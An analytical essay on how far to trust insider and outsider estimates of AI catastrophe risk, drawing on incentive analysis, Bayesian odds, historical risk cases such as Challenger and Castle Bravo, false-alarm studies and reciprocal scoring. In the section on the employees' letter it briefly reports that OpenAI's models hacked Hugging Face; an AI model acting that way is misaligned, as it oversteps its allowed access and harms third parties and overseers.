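Sacks told CBS in September 2026 that it made no sense for Amodei to run an AI company if he thought the technology would end humanity (quoted in Asianet Newsable's *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside'*). The usual answer is that if careful companies stopped, less careful ones would take the lead. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) calls this a trap rather than hypocrisy. The answer is coherent, but it also lets the company keep growing, so executives would give it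 whether or not they believed it.

### Reasons to play the danger down

Companies can also lose money if warnings lead to regulation or frighten investors. In a 2024 letter quoted by Digital Trends, insiders wrote that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight". According to Platformer, Meta has created four political action committees to fight AI regulation by US states and planned to spend $65 million in 2026.

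Huang is the clearest example of someone in the industry who dismisses the danger. He said there was a "0% chance" of the world ending in 2030 and called it irresponsible to scare people (Financial Express, *'Scaring people is unnecessary'*). His company, Nvidia, sells the chips that many developers use to train their models, so a slowdown could cost it a lot of money. But his estimate is practically the same as the XPT superforecasters' median for AI extinction by 2030, which was 0.0001%. Huang's incentive is a reason to give his statement little weight, but it isn't evidence that he is wrong.

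The same goes for Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. LeCun says he isn't worried, and Alexander notes that LeCun runs an AI company worth $3 billion. But LeCun dismissed such fears before he founded it. If Amodei's early statements count in his favour, LeCun's should too, although LeCun was working for Meta at the time.

Positions in the September 2026 debate mostly matched business interests. Martindale (2026), in *AI leaders clash over safety fears*, found that Western developers of frontier models favoured outside oversight, while supporters of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were far less keen. People may have adopted opinions that suited their companies, or joined companies they already agreed with.

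Individuals also face pressure to sound calm. Coxon says that executives and senior researchers speak mildly to the press but express fear in private. Researchers told Palisade Research that AI companies celebrate the people who build new models more than those who urge caution, according to The Standard's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risks*. If these accounts are right, executives' public statements understate how worried they are. But Coxon and Palisade's interviewees may not be typical of their colleagues.

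### How to discount a statement

An analyst can handle these motives by asking how much likelier someone is to make a statement if they believe in the danger than if they don't:

Odds of sincerity afterwards = odds before × (chance that a believer says it ÷ chance that a non-believer says it)

Suppose that 60% of insiders who believe AI could cause a catastrophe would warn the public, and so would 30% of those who don't, perhaps for publicity or to please their employer. A warning then doubles the odds that the speaker is sincere. Resigning is a bigger sacrifice, so suppose only 5% of believers and 0.5% of non-believers would resign and cite safety concerns. A resignation then multiplies the odds by ten. From a starting point of 50%, a warning raises the chance of sincerity to 67%, and a resignation alone raises it to 91%.

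These figures are invented, but they show that the ratio matters, not how dramatic the statement is. Anthropic plans to tell investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", The Standard reports. Companies selling shares have legal reasons to list every serious risk, so executives who didn't believe this warning might approve it almost as readily as those who did. The ratio would then be close to one, even though the warning is startling for a share offering.

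Because almost everyone who resigns over safety says so, the warning adds little once the analyst knows about the resignation. It would therefore be a mistake to multiply both ratios for the same person and conclude that the odds have risen twentyfold.

Sincerity is not the same as accuracy. To see how much a resignation says about AI itself, suppose that half of insiders would come to believe in the danger if it were real. Suppose also that 40% would believe in it even if it weren't, because the arguments persuade many people either way. With the rates above, the chance that a given insider resigns is:

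If the danger is real: 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 0.5% = 2.75%

If it isn't: 0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 0.5% = 2.3%

The resignation therefore multiplies the odds that the danger is real by only about 1.2, which would raise an analyst's estimate from 3% to 3.6%. Even proof that the insider was sincere would multiply the odds by only 1.25 (0.5 ÷ 0.4). If only 10% of insiders, rather than 40%, would believe in a danger that wasn't real, the same resignation would nearly triple the odds. So the weight insiders deserve depends mostly on how well their private information separates a dangerous future from a safe one.

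### What each insider gave up

*Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Hinton left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely about the risk. But Harford notes that Hinton also cited his age. He was 75, when many people would retire anyway, so his departure alone is weak evidence that he is sincere. His years of campaigning since then are better evidence, because he has had to tell the world that his own life's work might be a disaster. There is little doubt that he means it, though he admits that nobody knows how to estimate the risk.

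Daniel Kokotajlo took a larger financial risk. When he left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, which Alexander says could have cost him $2 million in shares. He refused believing he might lose the money, so whether he eventually did doesn't matter much here. Few people would risk that much for a belief they didn't hold. But his sincerity doesn't guarantee that his forecasts are right. He puts the chance of AI killing everyone at about 80%, and he also led the *AI 2027* scenario, which overestimated how quickly AI would improve at software.

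Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before his shares would have vested. He could have waited and then said the same things, so leaving early is strong evidence that he is sincere. He told Mills that he no longer had anything to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation, but he still holds shares in OpenAI. He would therefore gain if warnings made AI companies more valuable, and lose if they led to strict regulation.

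Fame could be another motive, but Coxon could hardly have counted on his post getting more than 100 million views. Jan Leike's similar post on leaving OpenAI in 2024 got 6.1 million, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 got about a million. Lichtenberg suggests that Coxon's post spread widely partly because the public had already turned against data centres. He also describes what the scholars Kuran and Sunstein call an "availability cascade", in which a claim seems more plausible simply because people keep hearing it. True and false warnings can both spread this way, so Coxon's larger audience doesn't make him more credible than Sharma.

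Hubinger kept his job, and no one has reported that he gave anything up. According to Axios, people saw his statement as either a communications blunder or calculated fear marketing. The more informative part may be his admission that Anthropic has no plan yet for controlling superintelligence and isn't clearly on track to get one. A company that wants customers to see it as the safest developer has little reason to advertise that. But Amodei says similar things himself, so Hubinger was taking a smaller risk than someone whose employer denies the danger. His statement is probably better evidence than an ordinary public warning but weaker than Coxon's resignation.

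The employees' letter of July 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*, is harder to interpret. It had 1,134 signatures at its launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and gained more later. The signers, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warn of "a real risk" that AI advances beyond people's ability to understand or control it. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. They don't give a probability of catastrophe, and they don't call for a pause (The Decoder, *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*). Fortune (2026) calls the wording careful and slightly vague.

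Most people seem to have had little to lose by signing the letter. Reuters' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks* reports that Anthropic publicly supported it and that OpenAI said the world might one day need to pace AI. Someone who thought catastrophe very unlikely could still want the option of slowing down. If 50% of people who believe catastrophe is a real risk and 35% of those who don't would sign, each signature would multiply the odds that the signer believes it by only about 1.4.

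The thousand signatures also aren't independent pieces of evidence. Metz and Ghaffary report in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt* that colleagues circulated the letter among themselves, and that it appeared days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face. Nobody knows how many employees saw it and declined to sign. Still, the letter makes it hard to argue that only a few safety researchers are concerned. Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientist of Meta's superintelligence lab, signed it despite his company's campaign against state regulation.

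### What industry staff say anonymously

An anonymous survey removes most of the incentives to impress the public or please an employer. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, researchers in industry were about as worried as academics. But the survey covered industry in general, so it doesn't show what Hubinger's or Coxon's colleagues think.

The evidence about what insiders know is mostly second-hand testimony. Samuel Marks, who leads research on scalable oversight at Anthropic, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Senior staff may be more worried because they see more. They may also have joined earlier, when a small company devoted to AI safety would have attracted mostly people already worried about AI. An anonymous survey of everyone at the frontier companies, including people who never post about risk, could help to show which explanation is right, especially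 if it also asked what respondents had seen that outsiders hadn't.

### The incentives of everyone else

AI safety researchers depend on funders who think the danger is serious, and much of their field would lose its purpose if the danger proved negligible. They may also want to stay on good terms with AI companies, which employ many of them and control access to the best models. *What just happened?*, an essay about the safety community, faults the community for hardly criticising those companies until recently. A researcher under both pressures might give a high estimate of the danger but avoid blaming anyone for it.

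Academics compete for grants and attention, which they can win by warning of extinction or by debunking the warnings. Changing sides can be painful. Alexander quotes Bengio as saying he "regretted his life's work". An academic who wanted only prestige would have found it easier to defend that work. Academics who hope for a job or research money from an AI company may prefer not to call its products a threat to humanity.

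Forecasters earn their reputations by being right or appearing to be right. Harford describes Roger Babson, an early 20th-century economic forecaster who prospered by heavily advertising his more successful predictions. Tournaments prevent this by scoring every forecast, but they cannot penalise anyone for underestimating the risk of extinction. A superforecaster who puts the risk at 0.1% is also unlikely to look foolish to colleagues who give similar estimates.

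Superforecasters' sponsors have interests too. Good Judgment benefits when people trust superforecasters over experts. Open Philanthropy, which has spent heavily on reducing AI risk, paid for both FRI's 2023 study and the superforecasters' review of Carlsmith's report. The researchers published the forecasters' low estimates anyway, which is fairly good evidence that Open Philanthropy didn't dictate the results, though it could still have influenced which questions they asked and whom they invited.

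## Were insiders or outsiders right about earlier technologies?

Neither insiders nor outsiders have been reliably right about dangerous technologies. Companies and managers have often played down risks in their own products. Scientists have also made serious mistakes when they had every reason to be accurate, and experts started some well-known false alarms. The clearest difference is within one organisation, NASA, where working engineers judged the danger of the Space Shuttle far better than their managers did.

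### Engineers and managers at NASA

In January 1986 the Shuttle *Challenger* broke apart shortly after launch, killing its crew of seven. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official accident report, the physicist Richard Feynman collected estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew on a single flight. They ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000, with the higher figures coming from working engineers and the very low ones from managers. Feynman pointed out that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

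NASA went on to lose two Shuttles in 135 missions, a rate of about 1.5%, as Big Think notes. If every flight carries the same risk p, the chance of exactly two losses is

(135 × 134 ÷ 2) × p² × (1 − p)¹³³

NASA lost two space shuttles in 135 flights. The probability of exactly two losses is about 24% at the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 per flight, and about one in a million at the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000. The flight record therefore favours the engineers' estimate by roughly 260,000 to 1. Forecasts of AI catastrophe can't be tested as decisively.

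The engineers may have been too optimistic as well. A press report quoted on collectSPACE, a space history forum, describes a later NASA study that put the risk at 1 in 9 on each of the first nine missions and 1 in 10 on each of the next 16, ending with *Challenger*'s final flight. On those figures, NASA had a 94% chance of losing at least one Shuttle in its first 25 flights. But NASA's *Shuttle Risk Progression* explains that this kind of analysis uses knowledge gained over 30 years, which includes how both Shuttles were lost. The flight record can't show which estimate was more accurate, because 24 safe flights followed by a loss are about equally likely at 1 in 100 and at the later figures.

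The managers could have made a better estimate from past launches. Louis Ullian, the range safety officer, had counted nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets, of which 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a fair failure rate for a mature design, and that special care might bring it a little below 1 in 100 but not to 1 in 1,000. Each Shuttle also used two such rockets, which doubled the risk. NASA officials objected that the rockets Ullian counted had carried no crew. Because the Shuttle did carry one, they wrote, its chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman couldn't tell whether they meant that it was close to 1 or should be.

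NASA managers also treated each safe flight as evidence that the next would be safe. On earlier missions, hot gas had eroded the rubber O-rings that sealed the rockets' joints. On one flight the erosion was a third as deep as a cut that had made a ring fail in a test, so officials claimed a "safety factor of three". Feynman compared this to a new bridge whose beam cracks a third of the way through under an ordinary load. Such a bridge has no safety margin, because the beam shouldn't have cracked at all. The O-rings weren't meant to erode either, so the damage showed that NASA didn't understand the joint. Managers then launched *Challenger* in record cold with ice on the launch pad, according to IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster*.

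NASA's distrust of risk figures dated from the Apollo programme. An early analysis gave the Moon missions less than a 5% chance of success, and the agency's head stopped such work because he feared the numbers would do "irreparable harm". Apollo then succeeded, either because the analysts had been far too pessimistic or perhaps because extraordinary care had overcome the risks. NASA's managers seem to have concluded that good design made such calculations unnecessary.

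Engineers didn't all agree either. Feynman reports these estimates of the chance that the Shuttle's main engines would cause a mission to fail:

| Who | Estimate |
|---|---|
| NASA managers | 1 in 100,000 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines | 1 in 10,000 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre | 1 in 300 |
| An independent engineer advising NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |

The people with the most to lose from a high estimate gave the lowest ones. But the highest estimate may have been too high, because the main engines never destroyed a Shuttle. If they had carried a 1% to 2% risk of doing so on every mission, NASA would have had only a 7% to 26% chance of flying all 135 without such an accident. NASA improved the engines over the years, so the independent engineer may still have been right about the early ones.

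Some AI executives dismiss the danger and others warn of it, so an analyst can't apply this lesson to AI simply by discounting what managers say. At Anthropic, senior staff are reportedly more worried than other staff, the reverse of what Feynman found. An analyst can still use the lesson by asking who works directly with the failures and whether their account matches management's.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares today's warnings about AI with those of the *Challenger* engineers. To the objection that the engineers had objective probabilities and people who worry about AI don't, it replies that the difference is only one of degree, since the engineers had no large statistical trials either. That isn't quite right, because Ullian had a record of 2,900 rocket flights to work from, while no AI takeover has ever happened. The comparison is a good reason to investigate when technical staff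 raise an alarm, but it gives little support to their particular estimates.

### Reassurance that failed

Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, led a large study of reactor safety for the US government, published in 1975. The Atomic Energy Commission, which had ordered it, was responsible for both promoting and regulating nuclear power. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a review for the European Environment Agency, Hansen and Tickner write that the study put the chance of an accident like the one at Three Mile Island between 1 in 250 and 1 in 25,000 per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year). That accident, a partial meltdown in Pennsylvania, happened in 1979.

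American reactors had run for only a few hundred reactor-years by then. Over 400 reactor-years, the chance of at least one such accident is 80% at the top of Rasmussen's range and 1.6% at the bottom. The accident is therefore strong evidence against the low end of the range but not against the high end. A range this wide is hard to prove wrong, and both sides of the nuclear debate could find a number in it to use.

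Engineers can measure how often a pump or valve fails because there are thousands of them. Estimating the probability of a combination of failures that nobody has thought of is much harder. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* says, in its summary of a chapter on Chernobyl and Fukushima, that such estimates depend on analysts' starting assumptions, and that planners had failed to prepare for a cascade of accidents beyond those the plants were designed to withstand.

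Bomb designers at Los Alamos predicted that the Castle Bravo nuclear test on 1 March 1954 would produce an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons, but it produced 15. Fallout reached parts of the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat, where it killed one fisherman. According to *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008), the designers understood the relevant physics but left out the decay of lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy. Vested interests can't explain the error, because the designers had colleagues near the test and so had strong reasons to get the number right. Outsiders couldn't have corrected them, because the calculation was secret.

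Manufacturers of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, had money at stake. In 1974 the university chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. DuPont, the largest manufacturer, argued for years that the theory was unproven. In 1985 British scientists reported that much of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing every spring. In 1987 governments agreed to cut production, and the following year DuPont said it would stop making the gases.

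DuPont's chemists knew how to make CFCs, but judging the danger required knowledge of the upper atmosphere, and Molina and Rowland knew more about that. They were right that CFCs were dangerous. They didn't foresee that the worst damage would first appear over Antarctica, where the ozone hole depended on reactions on ice clouds that their theory hadn't included.

### Alarms that came to nothing

Biologists themselves raised the alarm about recombinant DNA, which joins genes from different organisms. In 1974 Paul Berg and other leading researchers asked their colleagues to postpone certain experiments that might create dangerous microbes. In February 1975, scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed on safety rules. The technique has caused no known epidemic.

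The rules may have prevented an outbreak, but later events make this less likely. From the late 1970s the US authorities relaxed their restrictions in stages, and the number of experiments grew enormously without the outbreaks that people had feared. The biologists had almost certainly overestimated the danger of ordinary experiments, even though the rules slowed their own research. A warning can therefore be mistaken even when the speaker has no selfish reason to give it.

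Public health experts made a similar mistake in 1976, after a new strain of swine flu infected twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey and killed one of them. The strain resembled the one that had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919. Hansen and Tickner write that government advisers expected an epidemic because every new strain they knew of had caused one. Some scientists also thought that epidemics came every eleven years, and others thought that deadly strains returned after sixty or seventy. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country, but the programme reached only 40 million of 200 million Americans, and it led to some deaths. The epidemic never came, and the vaccine can't be the reason, because most people hadn't had it.

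The experts had inferred their cycles from a handful of epidemics, too few to show a pattern. One adviser suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of danger, but the committee never properly discussed the idea. Even so, vaccinating people may have been a reasonable gamble. The programme's budget was $135 million, while the flu pandemics of 1957 and 1968 had cost the United States $7 billion and $3.9 billion. If the vaccine could have prevented all of such a loss, a 2% to 3.5% chance of a pandemic would have justified the budget, leaving aside side effects. A warning can be worth acting on even if it turns out to be false, and this also applies to a 3% estimate for AI extinction.

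In 1942, Edward Teller, a physicist working on the atomic bomb, raised the possibility that its heat could make nitrogen nuclei fuse in a reaction that would spread through the whole atmosphere. Hans Bethe, another physicist on the project, calculated that the reaction couldn't spread because the burning region would lose energy faster than it produced it. The first test, in July 1945, did not ignite the atmosphere. Insiders had both raised and dismissed the concern without the public knowing.

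That calculation was correct, but the Los Alamos calculation for Castle Bravo nine years later was badly wrong. Both came from excellent physicists who cared about the result, so an observer who knew only their reputations couldn't have told which calculation to trust.

In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, the engineer Eric Drexler described machines the size of molecules that could copy themselves and consume living things, which became known as the "grey goo" scenario. In 2004 he and Chris Phoenix argued that factories working at that scale wouldn't need free-roaming machines that copy themselves. Nobody has built such machines, so events haven't shown whether they would be dangerous, even though people often list grey goo among the failed prophecies. Genetic engineers did carry out the experiments that worried Berg, so their safety record is much better evidence against his warning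 than the absence of grey goo is against Drexler's.

### Rutherford and Szilard

Insiders can also disagree about whether a technology is possible. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, told a scientific meeting that anyone who expected useful power from splitting atoms was talking "moonshine". The physicist Leo Szilard read about the speech in *The Times*. Within weeks he had thought of a chain reaction, in which each split atom would release particles that split more atoms, and he applied for a patent in 1934. The first nuclear reactor ran in Chicago in December 1942.

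Rutherford knew far more about the nucleus than Szilard did. He was right about the reactions known at the time, which used up much more energy than they released, but he wrongly treated them as a guide to all future ones. Szilard had only part of the answer, since he didn't know which element would work, and nobody discovered that uranium atoms could split until the end of 1938.

In AI, Rutherford's closest counterpart is an expert who says current methods can't lead to machines more capable than people. But Szilard is famous because he was right. Others had been promising atomic power since the early 1900s, and an analyst in 1933 would have struggled to see why Szilard deserved more attention than they did. The case is a reason to distrust confident claims that something is impossible, but it gives little help in choosing between a 0.38% risk and a 3% one.

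### Why a tiny risk estimate is hard to believe

Suppose a report gives a disaster a one-in-a-billion chance. Ord and colleagues point out that this is only the probability if the report's argument is sound. If the argument contains a mistake, the risk could be much higher. They write the full probability of a catastrophe X as

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

where A means that the argument is sound. Say there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument is flawed and, if it is, a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster. Then

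P(X) ≈ 0.000000001 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001

or about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Almost all of the risk now comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

The chance that a scientific argument has a serious flaw is probably at least one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite research suggesting that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them got as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. Hospital staff get about 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong, even though lives depend on them. Some flaws lie in the underlying theory. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, far less than its true age, because nobody yet knew that radioactivity produces heat.

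Ord and colleagues applied their reasoning to particle colliders. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in New York, physicists considered whether it might create a form of matter that would convert the Earth into the same matter. They noted that cosmic rays cause similar collisions in space all the time, and estimated the risk at less than two in a billion a year. Their argument took about 30 steps. If each step had a one-in-ten-thousand chance of error, the whole argument would have a 0.3% chance of being flawed.

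The argument that the collider was safe did have a flaw. It relied partly on the fact that the Earth and the stars we see have survived so many collisions. In 2005, after the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived, however rare such planets were. They corrected for this with a model of when planets form and still found that the collider was safe, with a risk below one in a trillion a year.

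The main fear about the Large Hadron Collider was that it might create black holes that would swallow the Earth. In 2008, Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano, a physicist at the laboratory that built the collider, responded with a series of arguments, each meant to hold if the one before it failed. Any black holes should evaporate at once. If they didn't, they should keep an electric charge, and cosmic rays would long ago have produced charged ones that got stuck inside the Earth. If they neither evaporated nor kept their charge, any that could swallow the Earth quickly would also have swallowed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Ord and colleagues praise this approach because the Earth would be at risk only if all the arguments were flawed.

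Mangano also mentioned probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). No one could be that sure of an argument. Even if the argument had only a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, and disaster had only a one-in-a-million chance of happening if it were, the risk would be 10⁻¹², which is 10²⁸ times higher than 10⁻⁴⁰.

Ord and colleagues thought the collider needed a further safety review by people from several fields. They assumed society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the machine, which meant that, with 6.5 billion people alive, the risk of disaster had to be below about one in 6.5 million. Even if the safety argument had only a one-in-ten-thousand chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be under 0.15%, and they saw no good basis for such a low figure. The collider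 started up anyway and has caused no disaster. That outcome is nearly as consistent with Ord and colleagues' view as with the physicists', because Ord and colleagues also thought a disaster was unlikely.

The weak point in their method is that its conclusion depends on the chance of disaster if the argument is wrong, which nobody knows. They accept that they could be mistaken, but show that even someone who gives their method only a 10% chance of being right should raise a one-in-a-billion estimate to about one in ten million. They also deny that the method would forbid everything, down to dropping a pencil. There is no plausible way for a pencil to destroy the world, so dropping it is no more likely to do so than holding on to it.

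Outsiders can contribute to this method. Only a physicist can calculate the risk assuming the theory is right, but someone from another field can study how often arguments of that kind turn out to be wrong, and may be less attached to the answer.

For AI, the point matters most for the lowest estimates. Some XPT superforecasters put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 below one in five million. If there is a 1% chance that their reasoning is wrong, and the AI experts' 3% is the best estimate in that case, the risk becomes 0.03%, at least 1,500 times the original figure. The superforecasters' median changes much less, rising from 0.38% to 0.64% even with a 10% chance of being wrong.

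Forecasters may already have allowed for their own mistakes, which physicists usually don't do in their calculations. In that case, correcting the forecasters' estimates for error would count the same doubt twice. But an estimate below one in five million leaves so little room for error that it is hard to believe the forecaster made this allowance. Allowing for error would also lower very high estimates, because an expert who is almost certain that AI will kill everyone is relying on reasoning that could be flawed.

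### Counting warnings

Individual stories can support either side, so some researchers have tried to count. Hansen and Tickner collected 88 warnings about health or the environment that critics had called false alarms. They wanted to know how often governments had regulated something that turned out to be harmless. To count as a false positive, a case needed actual regulation and at least "high confidence" among scientists, meaning 67% or more, that the feared danger didn't exist. Their list of cases gives these totals:

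| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Damage to the ozone layer |
| "The jury is still out" | 32 | Mobile phones and brain cancer |
| Alarm without regulation | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Too narrow a definition of risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk would increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False positive | 4 | The 1976 swine flu programme |

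Hansen and Tickner conclude that false positives are "few and far between". They count four in 88 cases, or less than 5%, but that is a misleading measure of how often warnings are wrong, because 32 of the cases are undecided. Of another 32 that they classed as either real risks or false positives, one in eight was a false positive.

The requirement for regulation also excludes some of the worst false alarms. Large studies found no link between the MMR vaccine and autism, but the scare doesn't count as a false positive because no government restricted the vaccine. That rule makes sense in a study of regulation, but it is the wrong test for someone who wants to know how far to trust a warning. If all 11 unregulated alarms were false, there would be 15 false alarms and 28 real risks, so about 35% of the warnings would be false. Some of the 11 were probably real, so the true share should be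 lower.

The verdicts are open to dispute. In *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) criticised an earlier version of the study for calling risks "real" when nobody had shown any harm. For example, he said it treated deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as facts and ambiguous statistical links as proven causes. This could hide false alarms by counting nonexistent dangers as real. Hansen and Tickner admit that other researchers might sort the cases differently, but remain confident that false positives are rare. It is hard to share all of that confidence, because their list counts the flavour enhancer MSG as a real risk.

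Allan Mazur, a sociologist at Syracuse University, chose older cases so that science would have had time to settle them. *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review in Resources, the magazine of the institute whose press published his book, reports that he studied 31 public controversies from 1948 to 1971. He judged 18 of the warnings valid and 13 mistaken, a false-alarm rate of 42%. Hansen and Tickner took some of their cases from Mazur, so the two counts aren't fully independent.

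Mazur's findings about sources are more useful for choosing whom to believe. Warnings were more often true when they came from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution than from a government official or a campaign group. Isolated warnings were also true more often than ones that appeared when the news was already full of other scares. The amount of publicity made no difference, which is another reason not to give extra weight to the most widely shared warnings about AI. With only 31 cases, some of these patterns could be due to chance. Rachel Carson, whose *Silent Spring* warned about the pesticide DDT, didn't work at a research institution and wrote during several other scares, yet DDT did harm wildlife.

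Both studies suggest that a warning that causes public controversy has a good chance of being at least partly true. But the "real risks" in these lists include contaminated mineral water, and none of the warnings was about anything that could have killed a tenth of humanity. An analyst therefore can't turn a 58% or 65% success rate into a probability of AI catastrophe.

### The cases nobody hears about

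Historians and journalists tend to write about disasters, so famous cases make insiders look worse than they are. Suppose insiders declare 1,000 projects safe and ten end in disaster. If people write books about all ten disasters but only ten of the successes, readers will think insiders are wrong half the time, when the true figure is 1%. The European Environment Agency acknowledges that most cases in its reports involve early warnings that nobody acted on. The first volume's editors asked industry for examples of needless precaution but received none they considered suitable.

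Records of false alarms are also a biased sample, because people soon forget a mistaken warning unless it was expensive or frightening. Hansen and Tickner started from lists by critics of regulation, which leave out both the forgotten warnings and the ones so obviously right that no critic attacked them. Their 88 cases therefore can't show how often warnings in general come true. A fair test would list every warning made in some field by a certain date, before anyone knew which would matter, and follow them all.

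Even that wouldn't work for human extinction, for the reason Tegmark and Bostrom gave. If 1,000 civilisations each developed ten technologies, and each technology had a 10% chance of wiping out its civilisation, about 350 would survive. Historians in every surviving civilisation could truthfully write that people had warned of extinction ten times and been wrong each time. Historians in a world where all ten technologies were harmless would write the same thing.

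Past doomsday predictions are weaker evidence against AI extinction than they seem, because no one would be here to discuss them if they had come true. The nuclear explosions of 1945 didn't ignite the atmosphere and no black hole has swallowed the Earth, but physics provides much better evidence that both dangers were negligible than our survival does.

Smaller disasters don't have this problem, because they leave people to record them. Ord and colleagues suggest checking whether the theory behind a risk estimate also predicts how often lesser accidents happen. The NASA managers' estimate would have failed that check before the *Challenger* disaster, since they had already seen eroded O-rings. An AI catastrophe that killed 10% of humanity could still leave billions of witnesses, so the absence of disasters on that scale is better evidence about the risk of catastrophe than about the risk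 of extinction.

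## Can long-range forecasts be tested before the outcome is known?

Researchers can't wait until 2100 to score a forecast, so they have looked for tests that give results sooner. They can score people on how well they predict one another's forecasts, or on how well they predict smaller AI disasters that could happen within years. AI systems now answer the same forecasting questions as people, which adds a fourth source of estimates. None of these methods has yet shown whether 0.38% or 3% is closer to the true risk of extinction.

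### How reciprocal scoring works

Reciprocal scoring pays forecasters for accurately predicting other forecasters' estimates. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes a version in which the organiser recruits people with strong records and splits them into two independent teams. Each person predicts the other team's median forecast, and the prize shrinks with the squared difference between the prediction and the actual median.

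Suppose the question is how likely AI is to cause human extinction by 2100. The five members of one team answer 0.2%, 0.5%, 2%, 4% and 10%, so their median is 2%. Three members of the other team then get these scores, where lower is better:

| Forecaster | Forecast | Distance from 2% | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 1% | 1 point | 1 |
| Eli | 4% | 2 points | 4 |
| Farah | 12% | 10 points | 100 |

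The organiser can pay Dana the same day. This also fixes a problem that Lehmann (2024) describes in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*. Experts who will collect their reward only if no catastrophe happens do best by reporting a risk of zero.

The case for the method is that the accurate answer is what Alexander, in *Mantic Monday 11/15*, calls a Schelling point, an answer that people choose without consulting each other because they expect others to choose it too. If everyone expects the others to try to be right, the best strategy is to try to be right as well.

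But people can also agree on an answer without doing the work. Karger and colleagues imagine three people forecasting deaths from pandemics over the next century, who win a prize only if their answers match. They could all do serious modelling and say 500 million, or all write zero. Either outcome is stable, because anyone who changes their answer alone loses the prize. Karger and colleagues propose including someone who everybody knows will do the modelling, so that the others have to do it too if they want to match that person's answer.

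This solution assumes that forecasters who study a question carefully expect other careful forecasters to reach the same answer. They have no reason to expect that on AI extinction. After eight weeks of study and discussion in FRI's 2023 adversarial collaboration, the sceptics' median estimate was 0.12% and the concerned group's was 20%.

### Accuracy or conformity?

The best evidence for reciprocal scoring is an experiment from June 2021. Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 people to forecast ten outcomes for the end of that month, such as COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices. They offered one randomly assigned group prizes for accuracy and another prizes for matching a panel of 17 superforecasters. A control group could win prizes only by lottery. On the main measure, the first two groups were about equally accurate and both beat the control group. On a second measure, which used each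 person's whole range of forecasts, the group rewarded for accuracy did slightly better.

Lehmann points out that these participants were predicting superforecasters, whom they may have considered better informed than themselves. So they had a good reason to search for the truth. A worried AI expert predicting sceptical superforecasters may not have that reason, because she may think they are wrong. Lehmann reviewed more than 25 methods of this kind and found the evidence too weak to recommend them yet, although he calls the results for reciprocal scoring promising.

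The method can also penalise people for knowing more than others. In Lehmann's example, players win a game by giving a picture the same label. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx should just write "lynx", because few others will know the species. Likewise, Farah in the example above may have an excellent reason for saying 12%, but she earns more by writing 2% if she expects that to be the other team's median.

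Karger and colleagues' remedy is large teams that share information freely. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of discovering a fact, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. This works for an obscure newspaper article, but not for an unpublished test result at an AI company, which outsiders have almost no chance of discovering. It also doesn't help when everyone has heard an argument and most people reject it, which is closer to the situation in the XPT.

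### What the best scorers in the XPT believed

Participants' own probabilities in the XPT didn't affect their reciprocal scores, which came from their separate predictions of what others would say. Hadshar compares the fifth of each group with the best reciprocal scores to the whole group:

| Group | AI catastrophe by 2100 | AI extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Best-scoring superforecasters (16 people) | 1.82% | 0.088% |
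| All superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Best-scoring AI experts (5 people) | 3% | 0.24% |
| All AI experts | 12% | 3% |

The best-scoring experts' median estimate of extinction risk is less than a tenth of the median for all AI experts, and lower than the median superforecaster's. If people who are good at predicting other people's forecasts are also good at predicting events, this is a good reason to prefer low estimates.

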